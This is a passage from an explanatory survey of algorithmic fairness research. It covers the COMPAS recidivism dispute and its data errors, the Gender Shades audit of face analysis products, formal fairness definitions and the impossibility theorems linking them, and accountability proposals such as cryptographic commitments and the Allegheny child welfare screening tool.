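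ProPublica confused the two measures in this reply. The reporters wrote that 45% of the black defendants rated higher risk had been misclassified, compared with 23% of the white ones. In their own data, 37% of black defendants and 41% of white defendants with a medium or high score had no new arrest. The original finding stands, but the reply would have misled readers about what it was.

Northpointe also objected that counting medium scores as warnings inflated the false positives. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica answered that counting only high scores widened the racial gap, with the false positive rate for black defendants going from about twice the white rate to three times it. ProPublica admitted one mistake, overlapping dates for four of 10,985 people, which did not change the results. Three criminal justice researchers, Anthony Flores, Kristin Bechtel and Chris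 Lowenkamp, sided with Northpointe. According to CJI, the institute where Bechtel worked, they reanalysed the same data and found no evidence of predictive bias by race.

These critics all missed the largest error in the data, which Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* by plotting the dates on which defendants had received their scores. ProPublica's records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 had been observed for two full years. The reporters had kept the people in this group who had a new arrest and removed those who didn't. As a result, the data included 998 too many reoffenders, which raised the two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

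The correction did not change the false positive rates that had caused the uproar. They stayed at 45% and 23%, because they are calculated only from defendants with no new arrest, and all 998 had one. The correction had more effect on the measure behind Northpointe's argument, the share of defendants with medium or high scores who had a new arrest. In the corrected data, this was 55% for black defendants and 49% for white defendants, and the gap had grown from four percentage points to six. Medium and high scores were less reliable than they had seemed, low scores were more reliable, and overall accuracy hardly changed. By then, Barenstein wrote, this was perhaps the most widely used dataset in the study of algorithmic fairness. Other researchers had been testing their methods on it without checking how ProPublica had put it together.

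Han, Greenewald and Shah (2025), in *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms*, reanalysed the Broward County records to see when people were rearrested as well as whether they were. Within the same risk group, they could detect no difference between black and white defendants over short periods. After about nine months, a difference appeared among people whom COMPAS had rated low risk, and it remained when they compared only people with the same score on the 1-to-10 scale. A study that followed defendants for six months could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that followed them for two years.

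This result fits neither side's account very well. In Barenstein's corrected figures, 27% of black defendants with low scores had a new arrest within two years, compared with 22% of white defendants. Northpointe's defence required the same low score to mean the same thing for both groups, and it did not quite do so. But if arrests are a fair measure of crime, COMPAS was slightly too lenient towards these black defendants, the reverse of what ProPublica's headline suggested. Han and colleagues thought the difference might come from unequal access to housing, work and social support after release, rather than from the software.

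### Face analysis, 2018

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research found commercial software that had a low overall error rate but a high one for a minority, like Hardt's hypothetical filter for fake names. They presented the work at the first FAT* conference.

"Gender Shades" tested software that labels a photographed face male or female, which is a simpler task than identifying the person. Existing collections of test photographs could not be used to check whether the software worked equally well for men and women with lighter and darker skin, because a product could misclassify most darker-skinned women and still score well overall. In one collection released by the US government, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were women with darker skin. In another, 86.2% had lighter skin.

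Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament. They chose three African countries (Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and three Nordic ones (Iceland, Finland and Sweden), all with a high share of women in parliament. Politicians were also convenient because their names and pictures are public. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of six skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The first three types counted as lighter and the other three as darker. Buolamwini and Gebru preferred skin type to race because racial categories differ between countries and include people of many shades. They judged sex from names, titles and appearance, and used only two categories because the products did.

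In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a Chinese company. Earlier research had found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian countries each did better on their own populations, so they included Face++ to see whether the same was true here.

| Share of faces misclassified | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
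| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

IBM's product misclassified about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and about one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Its overall accuracy of 88% did not show this gap. Separate figures for sex and skin colour would not have been enough either, because errors can be concentrated where the two overlap. Face++ made fewer mistakes on darker-skinned men than on any other group, so its problem with darker skin was limited to women.

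Picture quality explained at most a small part of the difference in error rates. The Nordic portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones and to vary less in pose, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, whose parliament had consistent, good-quality pictures of 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned members. The pattern was the same. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or on lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women.

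Skin colour itself may not have been the cause either. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that darker skin might be correlated with face shapes, or ways of looking feminine, that were rare in the companies' training photographs. Hairstyles could be an example. The companies did not disclose these photographs, so outsiders could not check. The test portraits had steady light and showed people facing the camera, so Buolamwini and Gebru expected more errors on everyday pictures.

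Sebastian Benthall, a researcher who attended the conference, wrote in a blog post, *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, that the speakers were proud to report that some of the companies had already improved their accuracy in response. Benthall did not name the companies or give new error rates, so the post is evidence that the audit had an effect but not that it closed the gap.

Part of the audience was pleased, but Benthall explained that others found it hard to celebrate improving a tool of automated surveillance. Software that recognises darker-skinned women more reliably can also make it easier to watch them. Buolamwini and Gebru cited research on police use of a related technology, face recognition. It showed that US police networks included at least 117 million Americans, and that officers were more likely to stop black people and run their faces through a search. Buolamwini and Gebru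 worried that a wrong match could lead to a false accusation. Better accuracy makes that less likely but doesn't address objections to the search itself. They wrote that accountability should also include consent and a way to seek redress, and that their study covered neither.

Skirpan and Gorelick had complained the year before that researchers rarely asked whether a system should be built at all. An accuracy test does not address that question either, and a company can meet its target by improving the product. Still, face analysis products were already on sale in 2018, and before the audit buyers had no published figures on how often the products failed for darker-skinned women.

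### Causes and judgements

All three audits established that a disparity existed, but the Google experiment was the best at isolating its cause. Datta and colleagues randomly assigned a sex to their simulated users, so they could show that the setting changed the ads without knowing how Google's system worked. The other two audits compared real defendants and members of parliament, whose race or skin type could not be assigned, and real people who differ in one of these ways usually differ in others too.

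ProPublica tried to get round this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. With age, sex, prior crimes and later arrests held constant, black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score. The 137-item COMPAS questionnaire did not ask about race, but Northpointe told ProPublica that its formula included education and whether the defendant had a job. Answers like these might explain the remaining gap. Tim Brennan, one of the company's founders, conceded that it was hard to leave out everything that goes along with race, such as poverty and joblessness, and said that accuracy fell without them. In a later dispute, equivant wrote in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the great majority of the 137 items played no part in the risk score, but outsiders could not see which ones did.

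Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, claim to have settled the matter with methods designed to separate causes from correlations. They conclude that race causes higher COMPAS scores, that the underlying data are already biased, and that models such as COMPAS make the bias worse. They also reject the argument that different rearrest rates explain the different error rates, because they know of no evidence that black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. This is a fair criticism of Northpointe's defence, which treats an arrest as if it were a crime. But without data on actual crimes, nobody can show that the true rates are equal either, so the size of any bias remains uncertain.

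Datta and colleagues argued that no scientific study can demonstrate injustice, since facts alone do not settle what ought to be. They called their result discrimination in the neutral sense that a difference in sex had caused a difference in treatment. They also gave their personal opinion that it was discrimination in the ordinary sense, even if no one had intended it and an algorithm had merely learned that men clicked more, because encouraging men more than women to seek highly paid work could widen the pay gap. A reader who thinks advertisers may target whichever groups are likely to become customers can accept all the study's measurements and still disagree.

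## Mathematical work on what fairness means

Northpointe and ProPublica judged the same COMPAS scores by different standards, each of which can be written as an equation. Computer scientists had been proposing such equations since before the first FAT/ML workshop, partly because researchers can only train a learning algorithm toward a goal they have stated exactly. In the autumn of 2016, a few months after ProPublica's story, Alexandra Chouldechova and a separate group of three researchers proved that the two standards conflict in almost every realistic case, whatever software produces the scores.

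### Four definitions

In the formulas below, A is a person's group, Y is the true outcome and Ŷ is the system's decision. Y and Ŷ are 1 for yes and 0 for no. P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) means the probability of a yes decision among members of group 0.

Demographic parity requires the same share of yes decisions in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The hypothetical firm that hired 40% of its white applicants and 20% of its black ones could meet this standard by hiring 30% of each. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) repeated two objections that Dwork and colleagues had raised. The firm could meet the standard while choosing its white employees carefully and its black employees at random. A lender that predicted every repayment correctly would not meet it if borrowers in one group repaid more often than those in the other.

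The 80% rule compares the same two probabilities as a ratio. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, took it from the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the US agency for job discrimination. If group 0 is the minority, a selection process has disparate impact when:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) / P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) ≤ 0.8

Comparing hiring rates by their ratio, as the 80% rule does, can give a different result from comparing them by their difference. An employer that hires 2% of one group and 4% of the other fails the rule, while one that hires 75% and 90% passes, although its gap is 15 percentage points instead of two. Feldman and colleagues acknowledged that the Supreme Court had resisted any rigid formula.

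Equal error rates, which Hardt and colleagues called equalized odds, compare only people who have the same true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for both y = 0 and y = 1

If Y = 1 means repaying a loan, people who would repay must have the same chance of getting a loan in each group, and so must people who would default. The groups then have the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate, which is the share of people who would repay whom the system refuses. Hardt and colleagues also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies only to people who would repay.

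Predictive parity starts from the decision and looks at the outcome:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 0) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = 1)

One definition of fairness requires that, among the people a system flags, the same share in each group turn out to have the predicted outcome. This share is called the positive predictive value, or PPV. Northpointe based its defence on PPV, while ProPublica's accusation concerned error rates. A perfect predictor would have equal PPV and equal error rates across groups.

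### Repairing the data

At the Montreal workshop, Friedler presented a way to meet the 80% rule by changing the data before anyone trains a classifier on it. Friedler and four co-authors, including Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, began with a test for whether the data needed changing. For example, someone could guess the race of the hypothetical firm's applicants from its decisions alone, guessing "white" for everyone it hired and "black" for everyone it rejected. The guess would be wrong for 60% of the white applicants and 20% of the black ones, an average of 40%. Tossing a coin would be wrong 50% of the time, so the hiring decisions carry information about race.

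Feldman and colleagues used this link in the other direction. If β is the share of minority applicants a firm selects, any rule that violates the 80% standard makes it possible to guess group membership with an average error of at most 1/2 − β/8. For β = 20%, that is 47.5%. An auditor can therefore check the data without seeing the firm's algorithm, by training the best available classifier to predict race from the other columns. If its error stays above 47.5%, no rule that uses those columns and selects at least 20% of minority applicants can violate the standard. But the test depends on the quality of the auditor's classifier, and it is almost useless when a firm selects very few minority applicants, because the threshold then approaches 50%.

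The repair itself works on percentiles. In an invented example, women's scores on a college entrance test average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A man who scored 500 did better than about 98% of men. A woman at the same percentile among women scored 750. The algorithm gives both of them the midpoint, 625. In general:

new score = M(F(old score))

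Feldman and colleagues repaired each column of a dataset by replacing a person's score with the median of the different groups' scores at that person's rank within their own group. With two groups, the median is the midpoint. Everyone keeps their rank within their group, and the new scores have the same distribution in every group, so nobody can guess a person's group, such as their sex, from the score alone. But because the method repairs each column separately, the way two columns vary together can still reveal a person's group.

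A firm can also move each score only part of the way, trading some fairness for accuracy. In experiments with census data on 48,842 people, a full repair by sex made predictions of who earned more than $50,000 only slightly less accurate. Accuracy, averaged over high and low earners, fell from about 74% to 72%. On a German dataset of 1,000 borrowers, a full repair by age reduced it from about 72% to 50%, no better than chance.

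Feldman and colleagues pointed out that the repair also has a legal difficulty. In *Ricci v. DeStefano*, the Supreme Court ruled that an employer had discriminated against the majority by setting aside the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their disparate impact. Changing test scores according to sex or race is open to the same objection. It is easiest to defend when the gap between groups comes from a flaw in the test rather than a difference in ability.

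### Equal error rates for a lender

Hardt and colleagues changed the cutoffs without changing the scores. They used 301,536 US credit scores from 2003 and counted people as defaulting if they fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the next 18 to 24 months. For a hypothetical lender that profits from borrowers with a more than 82% chance of not defaulting, they calculated how much of its maximum profit it could keep under different rules for setting the cutoffs for Asian, white, Hispanic and black applicants.

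| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equal error rates | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With a single credit-score cutoff for everyone, black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely to qualify than white ones. Equal opportunity corrects this by giving each group its own cutoff. Equal error rates cost the lender more, because credit scores predicted default less well for minorities than for white people, and the lender has to give up its better predictions for the white group. The lender also needs two cutoffs within a group and decides by a weighted coin toss for people who fall between them, which would be hard to explain to a rejected applicant.

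Hardt and colleagues regarded the lost profit as an advantage. A lender that only maximises profit has little reason to learn how to assess a small group, so creditworthy members of that group go without loans. Equal opportunity shifts the cost of poor predictions to the lender, which can reduce it by collecting better data.

Hardt and colleagues also proved a limit on their method by constructing two imagined cases in which group, score and outcome have exactly the same joint statistics. In the first, the score depends partly on a fact that reveals ancestry, such as the language a family speaks at home, which looks like racial profiling. In the second, the score depends only on income, which doesn't look like profiling because income directly affects whether people repay, even though it differs between groups. Any test that uses only group, score and outcome, as all four definitions do,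 must produce the same result for both cases. They therefore recommended their definition for "measuring unfairness, rather than proving fairness".

### Why predictive parity conflicts with equal error rates

Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a paper for the third workshop, used a formula that connects the two sides of the COMPAS dispute. It follows from counting people. In a group of N people with base rate p, Np have the outcome. If the false negative rate is FNR, the tool correctly flags Np × (1−FNR) of them. A share PPV of all flags is correct, so there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong flags for every correct one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the N(1−p) people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

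FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × (1−FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate but different base rates, only the first factor differs between them, so their false positive rates must differ too. The table gives an example in which both groups have a PPV of 70% and a false negative rate of 30%.

| | Higher base rate | Lower base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People with the outcome | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
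| Correctly flagged (70% of these) | 350 | 140 |
| All flagged people | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 60 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

A person without the outcome is four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second, although 70% of flags are correct in both. The tool's owner can equalize the false positive rates, but another measure then becomes unequal. Raising the second group's rate to 30% would add 180 wrong flags, and only 37% of that group's flags would then be correct, compared with 70% in the first group. Lowering the first group's rate to 7.5% while keeping 70% of its flags correct would mean missing 82.5% of the people with the outcome in that group, compared with 30% in the second.

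Predictive parity made some inequality in COMPAS's error rates unavoidable, but it did not determine the exact size. In ProPublica's data, the two-year rearrest rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white ones, which makes the factor p/(1−p) about 1.6 times as large for black defendants. A score with the same PPV and false negative rate for both races would therefore still have had a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for black defendants. The actual false positive rates, 45% and 23%, differ by a factor of 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of the black defendants who were rearrested.

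The rearrest rates were too high because of the error that Barenstein later found. The corrected figures imply rates of about 43% and 31%, so the conflict remains. The formula also takes base rates as given, so it cannot show how much of the difference between them reflects policing rather than crime.

Chouldechova then calculated how unequal error rates could affect punishment. Suppose a court adds six months in jail for everyone with a high-risk score and nothing for the rest. Among defendants who would not be rearrested, black defendants would serve an average of 1.3 months more than white ones, or six months times the 22-point gap in false positive rates. Among those who would be rearrested, the difference would be 1.2 months. If a high score led to help instead, such as a place on a treatment programme, the same gap would give black defendants more of the benefit.

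Differences in criminal history did not fully explain the gap, which persisted among people charged with misdemeanours who had similar numbers of prior offences. Chouldechova concluded that courts might sometimes want to equalise error rates even if that meant giving up predictive parity. But she also defended statistical tools, citing a large literature that had found them more accurate than professional judgement.

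### The theorem for risk scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that are probabilities instead of yes-or-no flags. The first of their three conditions, calibration within groups, means that in each group, for example, 30% of the people who get a score of 30% have the outcome. The second is that people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and the third is the same requirement for people without the outcome. For yes-or-no flags, the last two conditions would amount to equal error rates.

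No method can meet all three conditions except in two cases: the groups have equal base rates, or the features predict every outcome perfectly. A little algebra shows why. Let y be the average score of people with the outcome and x the average score of people without it. In a calibrated group, the average score must equal the base rate:

p × y + (1−p) × x = p

This simplifies to x = 1 − y for a base rate of 50% and to x = (1 − y)/4 for a base rate of 20%. If x and y must be the same in both groups, both equations hold only when y = 1 and x = 0, which means that everyone with the outcome scores 100% and everyone else scores zero. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are identical, and a system can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score, though that score would not help anyone make a decision.

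Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that coming very close to all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. They declined to recommend one definition over another. *On Fairness and Calibration*, by Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, showed that a calibrated score can still meet one error condition, such as equal false negative rates, but not two such conditions at once.

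### The cost of fairness in accuracy

The lender in the credit study lost money under every fairness rule, but might have lost less with a better algorithm. *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (Menon and Williamson, 2018), a prize-winning paper at the first FAT* conference, examines the highest accuracy that any classifier could reach at a given level of fairness. It derives the best possible rule for someone who knows the true probabilities, so no algorithm can avoid the loss of accuracy that remains under that rule.

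The rule depends on two probabilities for each person. One is the chance of the outcome given the person's features, η(x). The other is the chance, given the same features, that the person belongs to the favoured group, g(x). Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate classifier accepts everyone for whom η(x) is above 1/2. For a requirement similar to demographic parity, Menon and Williamson proved that the best classifier moves this cutoff according to g(x). In a simple case, it accepts a person if:

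η(x) > 1/2 + λ × (g(x) − 1/2)

λ is the weight given to fairness. In the hypothetical firm's city, an applicant from the northern postcode is 90% likely to be white, and one from the southern postcode is 10% likely. With λ = 0.2, northerners need a 58% chance of doing well in the job and southerners need 42%. The firm loses accuracy only on applicants between the old and new cutoffs. For example, it now rejects northerners with a 55% chance of success, so its decisions about them are right 45% of the time instead of 55%.

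The total loss of accuracy from imposing fairness therefore depends on how closely the features that predict the outcome also predict group membership, such as race. There is no loss if they reveal nothing about the group, but it can be large if they reveal a great deal. This fits the very different results of data repair on the American census and German credit datasets.

Demographic parity makes some errors unavoidable when groups have different base rates. If the base rates of two groups are 50% and 20%, a system that accepts the same share of both must be wrong about at least 15% of the people in one of them. This minimum occurs when the share is 35%, which is 15 points from each base rate. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) cites a general proof of this kind of limit.

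All these losses of accuracy are measured against recorded outcomes. Feldman and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that such a loss may be an improvement if those outcomes are only managers' past decisions. This applies less to loan defaults, which a lender can observe directly.

### What the formulas leave out

In January 2019, Friedler and Venkatasubramanian co-wrote *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019), which criticized the kind of work the two had done on data repair. The paper argued that fairness is a property of courts and workplaces, and that researchers are mistaken to treat it as a property of the software used there. Computer scientists learn to describe a system by its inputs and outputs and ignore everything else, which they call abstraction. The paper argued that this leaves out much of what determines whether people are treated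 fairly.

Risk scores are their main example. A vendor may guarantee equal false positive rates, but judges don't always follow the score. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 20% of harmless defendants in each group, and a judge detains every flagged black defendant but only half of the flagged white ones. The court then detains 20% of harmless black defendants and 10% of harmless white ones, even though the tool's false positive rates are equal. A score can also change what judges try to achieve. If they see a number for the risk of reoffending, they may focus more on locking up dangerous people and less on other purposes of punishment, such as rehabilitation.

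Selbst and colleagues also objected to moving a definition from one setting to another as if it were reusable code. Some methods assume that the recorded data are close to the truth, and others assume that the groups are really alike for the task. Percentile repair makes more sense under the second assumption. Judging which assumption is reasonable requires knowing the setting, and courthouses may differ from one county to the next.

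They objected to formulas as such on the grounds that fairness often depends on how someone reached a decision. Firing a worker because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal, although the outcome is the same. Even the 80% rule is only the first step of a legal argument. The employer can then try to show that a test is necessary for the job, and the worker can reply that an equally good, less discriminatory test exists. The definition by Feldman and colleagues covers only the first step.

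Researchers cannot choose between conflicting definitions of fairness by mathematics alone. Selbst and colleagues suggested that an employer screening résumés might worry less about false positives, which lead only to an extra interview, than about false negatives, which end a candidate's chances. In criminal justice, they thought false positives might matter most because these errors keep people in jail. Others could disagree with both judgements, and such disagreements are political. Like Skirpan and Gorelick, Selbst and colleagues objected to researchers settling these disputes in software while the people subject to the systems had little say.

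A good reply is that formulas make this choice visible. A county that leaves release decisions entirely to judges also has a false positive rate for each race, but it may never have calculated those rates, and nobody has to defend them. Kleinberg and colleagues noted that their theorem applies to human decision-makers as much as to algorithms. After the proofs of 2016, a county that buys a risk score can no longer reasonably accept a vendor's assurance that the score is fair in every sense, but it can ask which inequality remains and who bears it.

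Selbst and colleagues did not want to abandon mathematics, and they agreed that different definitions of fairness can address different groups' problems. The reply is a better answer to the charge that formulas hide the politics of fairness than to Selbst and colleagues' concern about who decides. Publishing a risk score's error rates does not give defendants any influence over which rate a county equalises.

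### The same limits in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since extended the results on conflicting fairness criteria and found ways around parts of the conflict. The older results each concerned a fixed combination of criteria, and *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) extends them to every finite checklist. It also contains a proof about removing group information from data. Suppose an algorithm changes borrowers' features until two groups look alike overall, among people who repay, and among people who default. If the groups repay at different rates, this requires making repayers and defaulters look alike too, which leaves the features useless for predicting who will repay.

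*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) shows that a classifier can have both equal error rates and predictive parity if people change their behaviour in response to it. Chouldechova's formula still applies, so an imperfect classifier can only achieve both if it makes the groups' base rates equal. It is unclear whether a court or lender could influence behaviour that precisely.

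Small violations may also be tolerable. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites a 2023 empirical study in which allowing small violations often made it possible to meet several criteria approximately. This is easiest when base rates are close. If they were 50% and 45% in the worked example, the false positive rates would be 30% and about 25%. Judges could also be given calibrated scores, with cutoffs chosen so that the final decisions have equal error rates. If base rates differ, the flags will then lack predictive parity.

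*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) recommends reporting several measures together, because a system can pass one test by failing another. As an example of a misleading result, it cites Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data to equalise the groups' base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity, but data from an audit of employers still showed a disparity of about 10%.

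Other recent work takes up the social objections. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines early warning systems that universities buy from outside vendors, and argues that buying them this way adds to the mathematical limits on correcting a finished model. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026) criticises formal definitions for reducing fairness to something engineers can verify. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) draws attention to the political conditions in which people design a system. *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness* (2026) proposes keeping the formulas, which make audits possible, and also requiring that the people subject to a system's decisions judge it fair. That would give them some of the influence that Selbst and colleagues found missing, though people who lose under a rule may reject it even if it is fair.

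The 80% rule is now politically disputed. In June 2026, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC guidelines containing the rule rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC planned to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, although other agencies could continue to apply them. Many computer scientists use the 80% threshold as a general convention, even for systems unrelated to hiring, so it may remain in their software after the EEOC drops it.

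## Accountability proposals and case studies from public agencies

The formulas for fairness assume that an agency applies one rule to everyone, but a person refused a benefit usually has no way to check this. At the Montreal workshop, Ed Felten and Joshua Kroll proposed a way to check it even when the rule stays secret. Kroll developed the idea in a Princeton dissertation the following year. Kroll, Huey and colleagues, including Felten, Barocas, David Robinson and Harlan Yu, then explained it for lawyers in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017).

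### Proving that an agency followed its own rule

If the tax agency published its rule for choosing audits, tax cheats would learn which entries on a return lead to an audit. Publishing the rule also wouldn't prove that the agency used it in a particular case. In an earlier blog post, quoted in the P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms*, Felten defined an algorithm as transparent if the public knows what it is, and accountable if the public can check that the agency ran it correctly.

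The scheme uses two tools from cryptography. The first, a commitment, works like a sealed envelope. The agency runs a file through a calculation that produces a short string of characters and a key. The string reveals nothing about the file, but the agency cannot later find a different file that matches it. The second, a zero-knowledge proof, lets someone convince a checker that a statement about sealed files is true without opening them. For example, a contractor could prove that she had paid enough tax on her sales without revealing her prices.

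Suppose a city pays emergency rent grants. Its program gives points for unpaid rent, children and low savings, and pays anyone with at least 60 points. The city keeps the point values secret so that applicants don't move money around to qualify. One applicant has two children and a month of unpaid rent, and scores 55.

1. Before it takes any applications, the city seals its program and publishes the commitment, perhaps in a newspaper, which fixes the date.
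2. When the woman applies, the city seals the data it will use about her and publishes a second commitment.
3. It runs the program, refuses the grant, and seals that result in a third commitment.
4. It produces a zero-knowledge proof that the sealed program, run on the sealed data, gives the sealed result.
5. The woman, or a tenants' group with the right software, checks the proof. Neither learns how many points a child is worth.
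6. If she appeals, a judge can order the city to hand over the files and keys, and can confirm that these are the files it sealed.

Every applicant's proof refers to the same sealed program, so the city cannot secretly use a more lenient one for an official's relative. The city also could not have written the rule to exclude a particular applicant unless it guessed her details before she applied.

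Decisions that involve chance need an extra step. The US State Department awards 50,000 residence visas a year by lottery, and an official could rerun the draw until a friend won, because each run would look equally random. Kroll and colleagues propose that the software derive all its random numbers from a single starting number. The department would produce that number partly from a number it had sealed in advance and partly from a source outside its control. They cite an employee of an American lottery association who was convicted of rigging draws with software he had installed.

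The scheme secures what Kroll and colleagues call "procedural regularity", and they acknowledge that a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one. The city could deduct ten points from everyone in a poor district, and every proof would still be valid. An agency can also prove some simple facts about its rule, such as that a woman's credit score would have been the same if she were a man. But the hypothetical hiring firm that deleted race and kept postcodes could pass the same test for race.

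The proof also does not verify the data. If the city has confused the woman with someone who has more savings, it will still prove that it calculated correctly, but from the wrong figures. She can discover the error only if the city shows her the data it used in her case.

Kroll and colleagues think that testing software from the outside is the weakest way to examine it, and they cite the experiment on Google's job ads as an example of the limits of such testing. Their own method would reveal more, but the software's owner has to build it in from the start.

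### The Principles for Accountable Algorithms

*Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* relied on written documentation instead of cryptography. It gave developers and product managers five principles to use in drafting a public statement about their system. Three of its thirteen authors, Friedler, Barocas and Venkatasubramanian, were FAT/ML organisers. Most of the thirteen worked at universities, but one was at Google and Barocas was at Microsoft.

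| Principle | What the makers of a system should do | One step in the impact statement |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Offer a way to seek redress and name a person who must fix problems promptly | Plan for risks that remain after development ends |
| Explainability | Explain decisions and data in non-technical terms | Let people see the data about them and ask for changes |
| Accuracy | Record sources of error and uncertainty, including the likely worst case | Check a random sample of the data by hand and publish the error rate |
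| Auditability | Let outsiders examine and criticise the system | Give outsiders a technical means of sending it test queries |
| Fairness | Avoid discriminatory or unjust effects on different groups | Compare false positives and false negatives between groups |

A system's developers would work on the statement during design, before launch and after launch, and publish it when the system went live. Some problems are easy to fix only early on. A team that discovers during design that its data cover few rural applicants can collect more, but after launch it may have to withdraw the product. The proposal leaves out privacy and experiments on people because its authors thought other documents covered these well.

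The statement has two weaknesses. Nobody has the power to reject a poor statement, so a company could answer every question and change nothing. It also has no question about whether the system should exist. *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), which cites the Principles among the standards then available, satirizes this omission. It describes a system for turning old people into food, and makes that system steadily more fair, accountable and transparent.

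There is little sign that anyone adopted the *Principles for Accountable Algorithms*. The OECD's online catalogue of AI tools lists them but includes no use cases. This is weak evidence, since a company could have used the Principles without telling the OECD.

Some later rules and documentation practices resemble the Principles. Since 2020, Canadian federal departments have had to complete and publish an algorithmic impact assessment before they start using an automated decision system. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a recent independent audit and publish selection rates by sex and race. Unlike the Principles, both sets of rules are compulsory. Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues presented at FAT* in 2019, are short documents in which developers report a model's intended uses and its error rates for different groups. These similarities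 don't prove that the Principles influenced the later work.

### The child welfare hotline in Allegheny County

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million people. When someone calls its hotline to report that parents may be neglecting a child, staff decide whether to send an investigator, often without having spoken to the family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given staff a risk score from 1 to 20. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) described their own work on the tool in *A case study of algorithm-assisted decision making in child maltreatment hotline screening*.

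The county already held records on mental health care, drug treatment, jail and earlier reports, and hotline staff could look them up. But reading everything about everyone named in a call could take hours, and staff might base one decision on a father's recent arrest but miss a similar arrest in the next case. Between 2010 and 2016, staff closed 52% of reports without an investigation. More than half of the children in those reports were reported again within two years.

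The tool estimates the chance that a child will be placed outside the home within two years if the county investigates. The researchers chose this outcome because the county records it and because it usually indicates severe maltreatment. Hotline staff also don't decide on placements. If the tool had predicted one of their decisions, a high score could have helped cause the result it predicted.

The researchers had 46,503 records of investigated children from 2010 to 2014, with about 800 variables. The first version of the tool was a logistic regression, which combines weighted facts into a probability. It used 71 facts about the people named in a call but nothing from the allegation, so a score could be low even when the caller had described an emergency. The researchers divided the probabilities into 20 equal groups to produce the scores. A score of 18 or more meant a "mandatory" investigation,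 though a supervisor could still cancel it.

After launch, the researchers found that they had overstated the tool's accuracy. They had put some siblings from the same call in the training data and others in the test data. Siblings often have the same outcome, so the training data in effect contained some of the test answers. They had also used the test data when choosing the 71 facts. With these mistakes corrected, a copy of the model gave a child who was later placed in care a higher score than one who wasn't about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A newer method reached 80%.

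They then checked whether a score meant the same thing for black and white children. Among children who scored 20, about 50% of the black children and 30% of the white children were later placed in care. A white child with a score of 20 was about as likely to be placed as a black child with an 18. The tool therefore overestimated the risk for white children relative to black children, the opposite of what many critics feared. But if the authorities remove black children from their homes too readily, these figures could reflect that bias rather than a difference in danger.

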